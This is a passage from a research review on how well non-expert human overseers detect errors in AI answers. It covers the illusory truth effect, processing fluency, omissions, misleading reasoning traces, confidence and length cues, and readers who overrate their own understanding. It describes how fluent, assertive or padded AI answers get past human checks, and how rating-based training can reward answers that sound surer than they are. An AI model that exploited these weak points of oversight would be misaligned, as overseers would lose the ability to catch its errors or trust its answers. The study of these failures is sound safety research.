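Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023) reconcile much of this in *Text validation*. They confirmed that readers slowed down at inconsistent sentences, but people asked to judge whether such sentences were consistent with the text missed almost half of the inconsistencies. People who instead received the sentences as direct questions answered correctly about as often as they did for consistent ones, so the information was still in memory. Singer and colleagues conclude that readers can detect an inconsistency without becoming aware of it.

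For an overseer, failures to notice errors matter more than slower reading times. An error that delays her by a few hundred milliseconds doesn't affect her verdict unless she notices it and stops. Beucler and colleagues measured lower confidence, which suggests that vague unease is sometimes worth following up, although they did not test whether people could learn to use it. The evidence for routine validation also comes largely from conflicts with earlier text or common knowledge.

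Wertgen and Richter wrote short stories in which a character made a true or false claim, such as that the sun is the biggest planet in the solar system. Some stories described the character as knowledgeable about the subject, and others as ignorant. On average, readers rated the plausibility of false claims at 2.41 out of 7 when the character was knowledgeable and 2.72 when the character was ignorant. They also took longer to read the false claims when the character was knowledgeable. The character's expertise did not make an obvious falsehood more plausible, and may have made it more jarring. But an overseer with no relevant knowledge may rely more on who is speaking.

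Wertgen and Richter discuss work by Foy and colleagues that found the opposite pattern for claims readers could not check. In one story, a party guest says there are wolves in the yard. People read this, and especially the sentence after it, faster when the guest was sober than when the guest was on drugs, which suggests that they accepted the claim more easily. Wertgen and Richter propose that a credible source makes an uncertain claim easier to accept but a plainly false one harder to accept. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, including whether the stories varied the source's expertise or trustworthiness.

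If this extrapolation is right, an AI system's good reputation will lead overseers to miss more of its errors, and the effect will be strongest where they know least. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) supports part of this with actual chatbot answers. It found that when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to reach the correct answer. This is a correlation, and people who are bad at spotting errors may come to trust chatbots more.

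Readers also revise their opinion of a source based on its claims. In Wertgen and Richter's stories, making a false claim lowered a character's credibility from 5.02 to 2.93 out of 7, a bigger difference than the one between knowledgeable and ignorant characters. An overseer could therefore pay close attention to the parts of an AI's answer that she knows about. A mistake there is a reason to doubt the rest, though the rest may be wrong even if those parts are right.

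### What the answer leaves out

An answer can mislead by omission even if all its sentences are true and consistent. For example, it might explain how to take a medicine but never mention that patients should avoid alcohol. The construction-integration model suggests why this would be hard to notice. A false sentence can remind readers of knowledge that contradicts it. When a sentence is missing, readers have no such prompt and must work out for themselves what the answer should contain, which requires a situation model of the subject. Non-experts often lack one, so omissions should be even harder for them to notice than false statements.

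This is an extrapolation, and there is little direct evidence about how often people notice omissions in AI answers. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sorts AI failures in conversations by whether the user reacted to them. In one case included in its definitions, a user corrects a factual error but overlooks that the AI has dropped one of her requirements without telling her. Transcripts can't fully show whether a user noticed an omission, because one who says nothing may have seen it and not minded.

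An overseer can spot some omissions by seeing how the AI reached its answer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that analyse records of website visits. Such a chatbot may report the share of South African mobile users who abandoned their shopping carts. If the analysis left out the filter for mobile users, the sentence would read the same and only the number would be wrong.

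Ninety people judged claims of this type, some with planted errors, including a missing filtering step. They saw either no explanation, the computer code, or a plain-language list of the analytic steps behind each figure. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate when they saw the list than when they saw the code or no explanation. The result covers incorrect claims in general, so it doesn't show how much the list helped with omissions. Even with the list, a person has to realise that a step is missing, which is easier when the claim names the group it should describe.

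### Errors planted in AI answers

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions most directly in *Is That Clear?*. They asked people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Each task had firm requirements, for example that someone must be able to install the lock within a week. Nobody told the participants that the answers might contain errors.

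In a pilot study, 21 people each saw one answer that broke a requirement and one that misreported a source. Six found the broken requirement and only one found the factual error. To catch the broken requirement, they had to compare the answer with the task instructions, so it was in effect a contradiction between two texts they had been given. The factual error was more like an unfamiliar falsehood, because they had to consult the source to discover it. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction we would expect given the three kinds of error.

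The main study had 180 participants and used only broken requirements. Each participant saw three answers, two of them faulty. People identified the problem in 38% of the faulty answers when the assistant replied at once, and in 30% when it first asked them two questions about their preferences. When they missed the problem, they agreed with the faulty paragraph 92% of the time. Most participants used AI regularly, and 143 of the 180 had said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves.

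After the assistant asked questions, people also spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged. They were more likely to accept an answer that broke a requirement if the requirement concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, a participant might say she wanted to install the lock herself, then receive a recommendation for a self-installed lock that would arrive too late. One explanation is partial matching, in which she overlooks the deadline because the recommendation fits the preference she has just expressed. Zheng and colleagues suggest a more social explanation, that the questions make people feel understood and so less inclined to check.

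These everyday decisions required no specialist knowledge, and all the information needed to catch the errors was available. An overseer of a technical answer would often have less to go on. She might also be more careful, because she would know that checking was her job and the stakes might be higher. However, two-thirds of the answers in this study were faulty, and rarer errors may be easier to miss.

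### Following an AI's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer might hope to find mistakes by following it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier steps a given step depends on. They took solutions to school maths problems from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next step again. If the step's meaning changed, they counted it as depending on the removed sentence.

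Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about which of four sentences a later step depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen-3's, so some models' reasoning may be considerably more misleading than others'.

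One example shows why the task is hard. A problem gives the length of a sprint as 60 metres, and the model later writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." This step changed when the researchers removed "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," even though the obvious guess is that it depends on the earlier sentence that restated the problem.

The example shows a limit of the method, since removing that sentence changed what the model wrote next but not necessarily its final answer. The participants also weren't looking for errors, and the models got every problem right. But the study does show that people read an AI's reasoning as a story about how it reached its answer, and that the story is often wrong.

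How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants from the reasoning. If she can verify every step of a proof, the proof is sound however the model produced it. A non-expert usually can't do that, and may instead treat the reasoning as a record of what the AI considered and feel reassured when it mentions a safety check. But she can't tell from the text alone whether the check influenced the recommendation.

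## Ease of reading, length and confident tone as signs of truth

An overseer who can't check a claim still has to decide whether to believe it, and how an answer reads may sway her. AI answers usually read well, with clean grammar, orderly paragraphs and a confident tone. Psychologists have found that people often take ease of reading as a sign of truth, although the size of the effect depends on what makes the text easy to read.

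### Processing fluency

*Processing fluency* is how easy something feels to read or understand. It describes the reader's experience, while clarity is a property of the text. A page of clear German is not fluent for someone who reads only English, and a chemist may find a dense formula fluent. Sources of fluency include familiarity, the sense of having met something before, and rhyme. People judge rhyming sayings to be more accurate than unrhymed ones, according to the review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*. Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together, and a coherent account can still be false. An incoherent text can also feel fluent, as it apparently did to the readers in Glenberg and colleagues' study who missed a contradiction and still rated their understanding highly.

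A review led by Schwarz (2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of making out the words, from the ease of understanding what they mean. Nearly all chatbot answers appear in legible type, so when one is easier to read than another, it is mainly because its meaning is easier to understand.

On the usual account, something unrelated to truth, such as having seen a sentence before, makes the sentence easier to process. The reader feels this ease without noticing its cause, and takes it as a sign that the sentence is true. The next section covers a similar mistake she may make about her own understanding.

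### Colour and repetition

In the best-known test of perceptual fluency, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in strong colours like blue and red, and others were in paler ones like yellow and light blue. Students judged the strongly coloured statements true more often than chance, and the paler ones true about as often as chance.

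Colour contrast had a small effect on judgments of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations (not the sensitivity d′). The effect may also be unreliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. When they combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

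There is much stronger evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer, which is known as the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later judge a mixture of those statements and new ones. They tend to rate the repeated ones as truer. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), for years the standard meta-analysis, covered 51 studies. The effect was d = 0.39 between people's first and second ratings of the same statement, and 0.53 between repeated and new statements.

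Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, have since combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported significant results, which gave them reason to suspect publication bias. After correcting for small studies with inflated results, they estimated the effect at 0.37 on a scale much like d (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones.

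Friedman and colleagues observe that many chatbots give an answer, explain it, then state it again. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repeating the gist of a statement in new words made it seem truer by at least as much as repeating it exactly, though only 16 of the 366 results came from tests of rewording. A closing summary might therefore make the conclusion seem truer while adding no support for it. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments mostly repeated isolated sentences, and an overseer can tell that a summary repeats what came before.

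What people do when they first read a statement makes a large difference:

| Task at first reading | Later effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Only reading or listening | 0.47 |
| A judgement unrelated to truth, such as how interesting the statement is | 0.42 |
| Judging whether the statement is true | 0.10 (could be zero) |

*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) also reports no illusory truth effect when people focus on accuracy. An overseer who questions each claim as she reads it should therefore be better protected than one who reads to the end for the general sense before deciding. Telling people that some statements would be false made no reliable difference. The protection from judging truth early also seems to fade after about two days, so it may not help an overseer who sees the same claim again the following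 week.

### Whether knowledge protects

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth (2015)* that repeating a statement made it seem truer even when it contradicted something participants knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition could sway people only on matters they knew nothing about. The study measured participants' knowledge after they had seen the statements, so the experiment could have affected the measurements. A follow-up, *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, measured knowledge beforehand and again found that knowledge did not protect people from the effect.

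Fazio and colleagues explained their result with a model in which fluency comes first. Let F be the chance that a statement feels fluent enough to accept, K the chance that the reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, and G the chance that she guesses "true" when she has neither to go on. In the two simplest models, the chance that she calls a false statement true is

$$\text{fluency first: } F + (1-F)(1-K)G, \qquad \text{knowledge first: } (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)G].$$

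If she always retrieves the knowledge (K = 1), she still accepts the falsehood with probability F in the fluency-first model, but never accepts it in the knowledge-first model.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect (2025)* challenges the fluency-first model. A reanalysis of seven earlier datasets found that refined versions of the fluency-first and knowledge-first models fitted the data about equally well. In a new experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition had its smallest effect on the implausible falsehoods (d = 0.17, against 0.25 for plausible ones and 0.37 for true statements), and only the knowledge-first model fitted the results. In a second experiment, helpful hints made people much better at telling true from false but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model still fitted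 better, though not well. Knowledge probably takes priority when people recall it, which they don't always do.

The dispute matters most for overseers who know something about the subject. A reader facing an unfamiliar falsehood has no knowledge that could stop a fluent sentence from seeming true. In her case K is zero and both formulas reduce to F + (1 − F)G, so the models give the same prediction.

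### When ease is a fair cue

Relying on fluency can be reasonable. Christian Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) proposes that people treat fluency as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two tend to go together. He tested this by training people on statements in which fluency went with falsehood. Afterwards they judged fluent statements to be less true, even when the fluency came from a different source.

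Good prose could be a useful cue for a similar reason. Writing a clear explanation of, say, kidney failure used to take education and effort, and people with both were more likely to get the facts right. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relates this to costly signalling theory, according to which a signal is trustworthy only if it is too hard to fake.

How much a cue is worth depends on how much more often it accompanies truth than falsehood:

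$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fluent})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose half of all answers are right, and that 80% of the right ones read smoothly but only 40% of the wrong ones do. Right answers are then twice as likely as wrong ones to read smoothly, so a smooth answer has a 67% chance of being right. If an AI makes 98% of both kinds read smoothly, that chance is only 50%. A reader who still assumes the old 2-to-1 ratio will put it at 67%. In signal detection terms, she leans further towards accepting answers without getting better at telling right from wrong.

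### Do language models break the link?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Good prose used to go with competence.
2. Language models write well whether or not they are right.
3. Readers still take good prose as a sign of truth.
4. A non-expert has little else to judge by.

If all four hold, non-expert overseers will accept more wrong answers than they would if they ignored the prose.

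Good prose plausibly went with competence before language models, and there is some evidence for this from the job market. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models, employers were willing to pay more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job, which took effort to write. But a link between effort and ability at work doesn't establish a link between good prose and true claims, and advertisers were writing fluent falsehoods long before AI.

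Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested whether readers can tell fluent AI fabrications from the truth. With no other signal, their 81 participants gave fabricated summaries an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because the researchers chose the fabrications, the result shows that fluent falsehoods can pass as true, but not how often models write them.

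The evidence is most divided on whether readers keep relying on the cue. Employers on Freelancer.com apparently did not, since they stopped paying more for tailored applications once language models made them easy to write. Unkelbach's participants also learned to distrust fluency. However, Silva and colleagues found that this was harder to teach when the fluency came from repetition, and that people who had learned to distrust fluency from colour contrast did not apply the lesson to repetition. The employers and experimental participants also found out when the cue had misled them, whereas an overseer of unfamiliar answers may never find out which ones were wrong.

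Fluency could also lose its influence when every answer is fluent. One theory holds that readers respond to a statement being easier than they expected, rather than to ease itself, so uniformly polished prose would not stand out. There is little evidence either way. Most repetition experiments show each person a mix of repeated and new statements. Only five of the results Ye and colleagues collected compared people who saw only repeated statements with people who saw only new ones. The average effect in those five was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61.

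The last premise holds only when the overseer has nothing but the answer to go on. If she checks a reference book or runs the code, she has better evidence than the prose.

### Simplified science

Ease of understanding can also make readers feel that they don't need an expert. Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and colleagues call this the *easiness effect*. In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), laypeople who read easier scientific texts relied more on their own judgement of the claims and felt less need to consult an expert. *When science becomes too easy* (2017) compared genuine articles written for the public with genuine articles written for experts. Laypeople agreed more with the claims in the articles for the public and were more confident in their own judgement of them.

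Popular articles differ from technical ones in more than ease of reading. For example, they may leave out caveats, and a reader who sees no doubts has good reason to agree more. Agreeing is also not a mistake if the claims are true. An overseer should worry instead that readers lose interest in expert advice, because simplifying a text doesn't give them the knowledge needed to judge it. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract in simple terms will follow the explanation more easily, and so may not show the contract to a lawyer. This example extrapolates from journalism to chatbots, but only slightly, since chatbots simplify on request.

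### Hard-to-read type

Song and Schwarz (2008) used the Moses illusion to test whether people read more carefully when text is harder to read. Participants were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although in the Bible story it was Noah. When the question was in a clear typeface, 88% answered "two" without noticing the mistake, compared with 53% when the typeface was hard to read. The proposed explanation was that difficulty alerts readers to a problem, which makes them think more analytically.

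Later work undermined that explanation. An influential experiment had found that students solved more trick maths problems when the print was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. The hard-to-read print slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that it made them reason more carefully. Meyer and colleagues did not retest the Moses question, so Song and Schwarz's result may still hold for errors of that kind, but there is no longer the same reason to expect hard-to-read print to help more widely.

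Hard-to-read type also has drawbacks. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* summarises another of Song and Schwarz's studies, in which people who read exercise instructions in an unclear typeface expected the exercise to take longer and were less willing to do it. An overseer who struggles with the print might skip more of the answer. If poor legibility did lower belief, it would presumably do so for true and false sentences alike, so she would accept answers less readily without judging them any better.

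### Length and confidence in AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest test of these cues with AI answers. The researchers compared how confident a model was in its answers with how confident its explanations made people. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

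In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues scored these estimates by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and rating every right answer above every wrong one scores 1.

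| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models thus had information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers. People were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, often giving high ratings to answers that were much less likely to be right than the ratings implied.

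People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic did not do reliably better. Their AUC for GPT-3.5's answers was 0.60, against 0.58 for the others. But self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of real knowledge, so this doesn't show that expertise is useless.

The second experiment, with 179 new participants, varied the explanations. Each said the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. The researchers assigned these versions regardless of whether the answer was right.

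People believed answers that said "I am sure" more than those that said "I am somewhat sure", and believed "I am not sure" least. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference. Both scores were low partly because the study deliberately made the statements of confidence uninformative.

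Longer explanations made people more likely to accept answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues take this as a sign that people read shallowly and used length itself as a cue. People may instead have judged the reasons but lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with them.

The researchers then reanalysed the second experiment to see what would happen if the model's wording matched its actual confidence. They kept only the cases in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the truth than with ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone could therefore be a useful cue if models used it only when it was justified. The section on measures that change the answer covers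 other changes of wording.

Better judgements of the AI did not lead to better answers. After rating the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, people chose their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% with PaLM 2, which was right 47% of the time, so they did slightly worse than they would have by always accepting the model's answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise their scores either. People could learn from the wording that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one. That warning would still be useful to an overseer who can send doubtful answers to an expert.

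Length does not always make people more accepting. Friedman and colleagues' estimates for reasoning problems give a d′ of about −0.1 for short answers, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones. People leaned towards acceptance about equally for short and long answers. These figures are rough, but they suggest that some explanation helps readers judge an answer when they can follow the logic themselves. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants could not have followed the logic on specialist questions.

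### What raters reward

The people who rate AI answers for training respond to the same features. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which people preferred longer, more detailed explanations, and another study in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive even though the extra length added no information. Rewarding length can be reasonable, since a longer answer may cover more of the question, but it becomes a problem when raters reward padding because they can't tell it from substance.

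In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked people to mark the factual errors. The tone skewed how many errors people reported, and assertive answers seemed more accurate than they were. Ratings can therefore be misleading even when raters are told to look only for errors.

Citations can also mislead, even though readers can check them. *Search Arena* (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by AI systems that search the web. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Readers seldom open the sources, as Ouyang and Narechania's students showed, so they can end up trusting citations that nobody has checked.

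The amount of supporting material is a poor guide to truth, even when the sources are relevant. Zhang, Huang and colleagues built a program that searched the web for evidence on each claim in 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model had judged false. The density of evidence separated true answers from false ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.47. They note that many web pages can support a popular misconception.

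Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may sound surer than they are because they are trained on human ratings. If raters prefer long and convincing explanations, models learn to write them. The 2024 RLHF experiment described in the first section, in which people's approval rose but correctness did not, was an early demonstration of this danger. Steyvers and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve raters. A language model generates each piece of text to fit what came before, so once it has stated an answer, it may produce text that makes that answer look right. If so, changing how people rate answers would not be enough to make a model's tone match its confidence.

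## How readers overrate their own understanding

A confident tone affects how sure an overseer is of an answer. She also has to judge whether she has understood the answer well enough to approve it. If she wrongly thinks she has, she will see no need to reread it, look things up or ask an expert.

Psychologists have studied two versions of this mistake. One is an error in *metacomprehension*, a reader's judgement of how well they have understood a text. The other is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they can explain how something works until they try. Metacomprehension always concerns a particular text, while people can have the illusion about a zip or a toilet without reading anything. An overseer who reads an answer about kidney dialysis may correctly judge that she followed the text, but wrongly think she could now explain how dialysis cleans the blood.

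### Measuring metacomprehension

In the usual experiment on metacomprehension, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each one, then take the tests. Suppose an overseer does this with five passages from an AI answer:

| Passage | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 65% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 40% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 80% | 63% |

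*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Hers is poor, because she expects to score 17 points more than she does. *Relative accuracy* is how well her judgements rank the passages she understood better above those she understood worse. Researchers often measure it with the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which looks at every pair of passages:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

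C is the number of pairs in which she did better on the passage she expected to do better on, and D is the number in which she did worse on that passage. Ties don't count. Gamma is 1 if she ranks every pair correctly, −1 if she ranks every pair wrongly, and about 0 if she is guessing. She ranks six of the ten pairs in the table correctly and four wrongly, so gamma is 0.2. The share of untied pairs she ranks correctly is (1 + γ)/2, which is 60% here.

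If she lowered all five predictions by 17 points, she would no longer be overconfident on average, but gamma would still be 0.2. Calibration can therefore improve without any change in relative accuracy, much as response bias can change without any change in sensitivity. Telling an overseer that people overrate their understanding might make her less confident, but it wouldn't help her choose which passage to reread.

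Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* that average gammas, which measure how well readers judge which texts they understood better, cluster around 0.25 to 0.27. At 0.27, a reader who says she understood text A better than text B is right in about 64% of untied pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz, Golke and Wittwer found an average of 0.24, or 62% of pairs, and a 2023 meta-analysis by Yang and colleagues also found limited accuracy.

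These figures may understate what readers can do. *Metacomprehension*, a 2007 review by Dunlosky and Lipko, called people's accuracy at judging their own understanding "quite poor", but argued that the most common way of measuring it might lower it. The review described another method with which people were very accurate. But readers do worse than usual when the texts they are ranking overlap in topic, as the parts of a single AI answer normally do. Most of this research used students and educational texts, so applying it to overseers is an extrapolation.

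### Why readers misjudge what they have understood

The leading explanation is the *cue-utilisation* account. Readers can't inspect their own understanding directly, so they infer it from cues, and their accuracy depends on how well those cues reflect what they understood. Some cues are available before reading, such as how familiar or interesting the topic is. Others come from reading, such as how easy the text felt and how much of it they can recall.

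When researchers have asked learners how they judged their own understanding, most have said they relied on how much of the text they could remember. But what a reader can recall shortly after reading may come largely from her textbase, while a good test of understanding depends on her situation model. The reader who learned by rote that heart valves open only one way would recall that sentence easily and might rate her understanding highly. She would discover that she had overrated it only if someone asked her what happens when a valve leaks. Tasks such as writing a summary after a delay can improve relative accuracy by giving readers better cues, and the section on measures that change how the overseer reads covers them.

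Familiarity may be especially misleading for someone who reads an answer to her own question, since she has already thought about the topic and may have expectations about the answer. Xu and colleagues studied 70 first-year students in China, some of whom had to predict a text's content before reading it. For texts that explained a subject, the students who made predictions judged their understanding less accurately than those who didn't. The researchers think this was probably because of the students' limited knowledge of the subjects and the demands of the task. A non-expert overseer with firm expectations may be in a similar position, though the researchers didn't ask these students to check anything.

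Simple introductions may also mislead readers about how much there is to know. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) considers two possibilities. An introduction that makes a complex topic look easy could raise readers' confidence more than their knowledge. One that stresses the topic's complexity could remind readers that they are novices and so keep their confidence in line with what they know. Chatbots can write either kind, but an overseer who asks for a simple explanation is more likely to get one that makes the topic look easy.

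People who learn quickly are not necessarily better at judging what they have learned. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 2,406 people and found that better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. They remembered more of the items they had expected to forget, so the problem was underconfidence. Two further studies, of 102 and 481 adults, found the same pattern.

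These studies tested memory for separate items rather than understanding of a text, and a good learner may still know nothing about the subject of an AI answer. Underconfidence is also less dangerous for an overseer than overconfidence, though it might lead her to waste time checking a passage she had understood. But the result is a reason not to assume that a bright overseer will know which parts of an answer she hasn't understood.

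### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a 7-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
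3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question that they could get right only if they knew how the thing worked, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. The first experiment had only 16 participants, but others have since found the effect many times. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. They also tested whether power makes this illusion of understanding worse, which could matter for overseers who are managers. Power made people more overconfident in general but had little effect on the illusion.

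People's explanations often contain little detail. Keil (2010) reports in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people may name only one or two correct components of a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle, and may connect even those wrongly. When drawing a bicycle, many people loop the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle almost impossible to steer.

People overrate their knowledge of explanations more than other kinds of knowledge. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, the illusion was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) notes that it was absent for procedures, such as how to cook a dish. General overconfidence would have affected all of these similarly, so something about explanations must make people's knowledge of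 them harder to judge.

Rozenblit and Keil offered several reasons why people overrate their own understanding. When people can see an object's parts, they may mistake what they can see for what they know. They may also confuse different levels of explanation, so that knowing what a part does feels like knowing how it does it. Explanations are also harder to test oneself on than facts, because a person can either name the capital of Peru or not, while an explanation has no obvious end. Finally, people seldom have to give full explanations, so they rarely discover that they can't.

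Everyday language encourages people to confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a wireless speaker usually wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* uses this example to argue that people asked how well they understand a mechanism may instead answer an easier question about use. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* makes a similar point about natural phenomena, where people assume that understanding what they can observe means understanding the mechanism.

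An AI answer could produce the same confusion. Suppose it recommends an index to speed up a slow database, and explains that an index lets the database find records without searching all of them. The overseer now knows what an index is for, but to judge whether this one will help with these searches, she would have to know how the database uses it. The answer's reasoning is also visible while she reads, like the parts of a bicycle, and she may not notice how little of it she can reproduce until she closes the window. This is an extrapolation from experiments on household objects.

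### What a fall in ratings means

The usual explanation for the lower ratings is that trying to explain something shows people what they don't know about it. If so, trying to explain a zip should make people less sure that they understand zips, but not less sure that they understand snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. They had people rate how well they understood six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead. The table gives the average fall in ratings on the 7-point scale.

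| Experiment | Rating of the thing explained | Ratings of the other five | Ratings after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2: devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural events and economics | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Explaining one thing made people less sure that they understood others, even when the things were as different as zips and earthquakes. Their ratings of their own understanding fell only slightly, and explaining did not cause the whole drop, since ratings also fell among people who had only copied a text. In the second experiment, ratings fell about half as much after copying as after explaining. Studies that only compare ratings before and after an explanation may therefore exaggerate its effect, though Meyers and colleagues note that ratings fell little or not at all in the comparison groups of most earlier studies.

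Meyers and colleagues suggest that people who fail to explain one thing come to doubt their knowledge in general. If they had been overconfident, this would improve their calibration, but not necessarily their relative accuracy, because they would lower their ratings for things they understand as well as for things they don't. The experiments didn't measure how much people knew, so they can't show whether either improved. An overseer who tries to explain part of an answer may therefore become humbler about all of it without learning which part she has misunderstood.

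### Treating available knowledge as one's own

People may also mistake knowledge they can easily look up for knowledge they have. Meyers and colleagues list this among the proposed causes of the illusion, giving the example of someone with an internet-connected phone. In experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), people who had searched the internet for explanations later rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics they had not looked up.

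*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, extends the idea to AI. It suggests that people may feel they already know what they could find out by asking an AI, and that they may overestimate what the AI knows or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. It predicts that these illusions will grow as information becomes easier to access. The essay extrapolates from the earlier findings and does not test these claims.

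Relying on other people's knowledge is often sensible. Keil argues that science depends on it, because scientists' own theories also have gaps. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners have only a modest understanding of how the raw signals become results, but they have good reason to trust the specialists who do. They also know whom to ignore, such as an astrologer with sincere beliefs about the brain.

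An overseer is in a more awkward position than these scientists because her knowledge would come from the system she is supposed to check. A scientist who relies on a scanner specialist doesn't usually have to decide whether the specialist is right. If the overseer forgets that her understanding of dialysis came entirely from the AI's answer, she may think she has confirmed the answer when she has only compared it with itself.

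### Tests with AI

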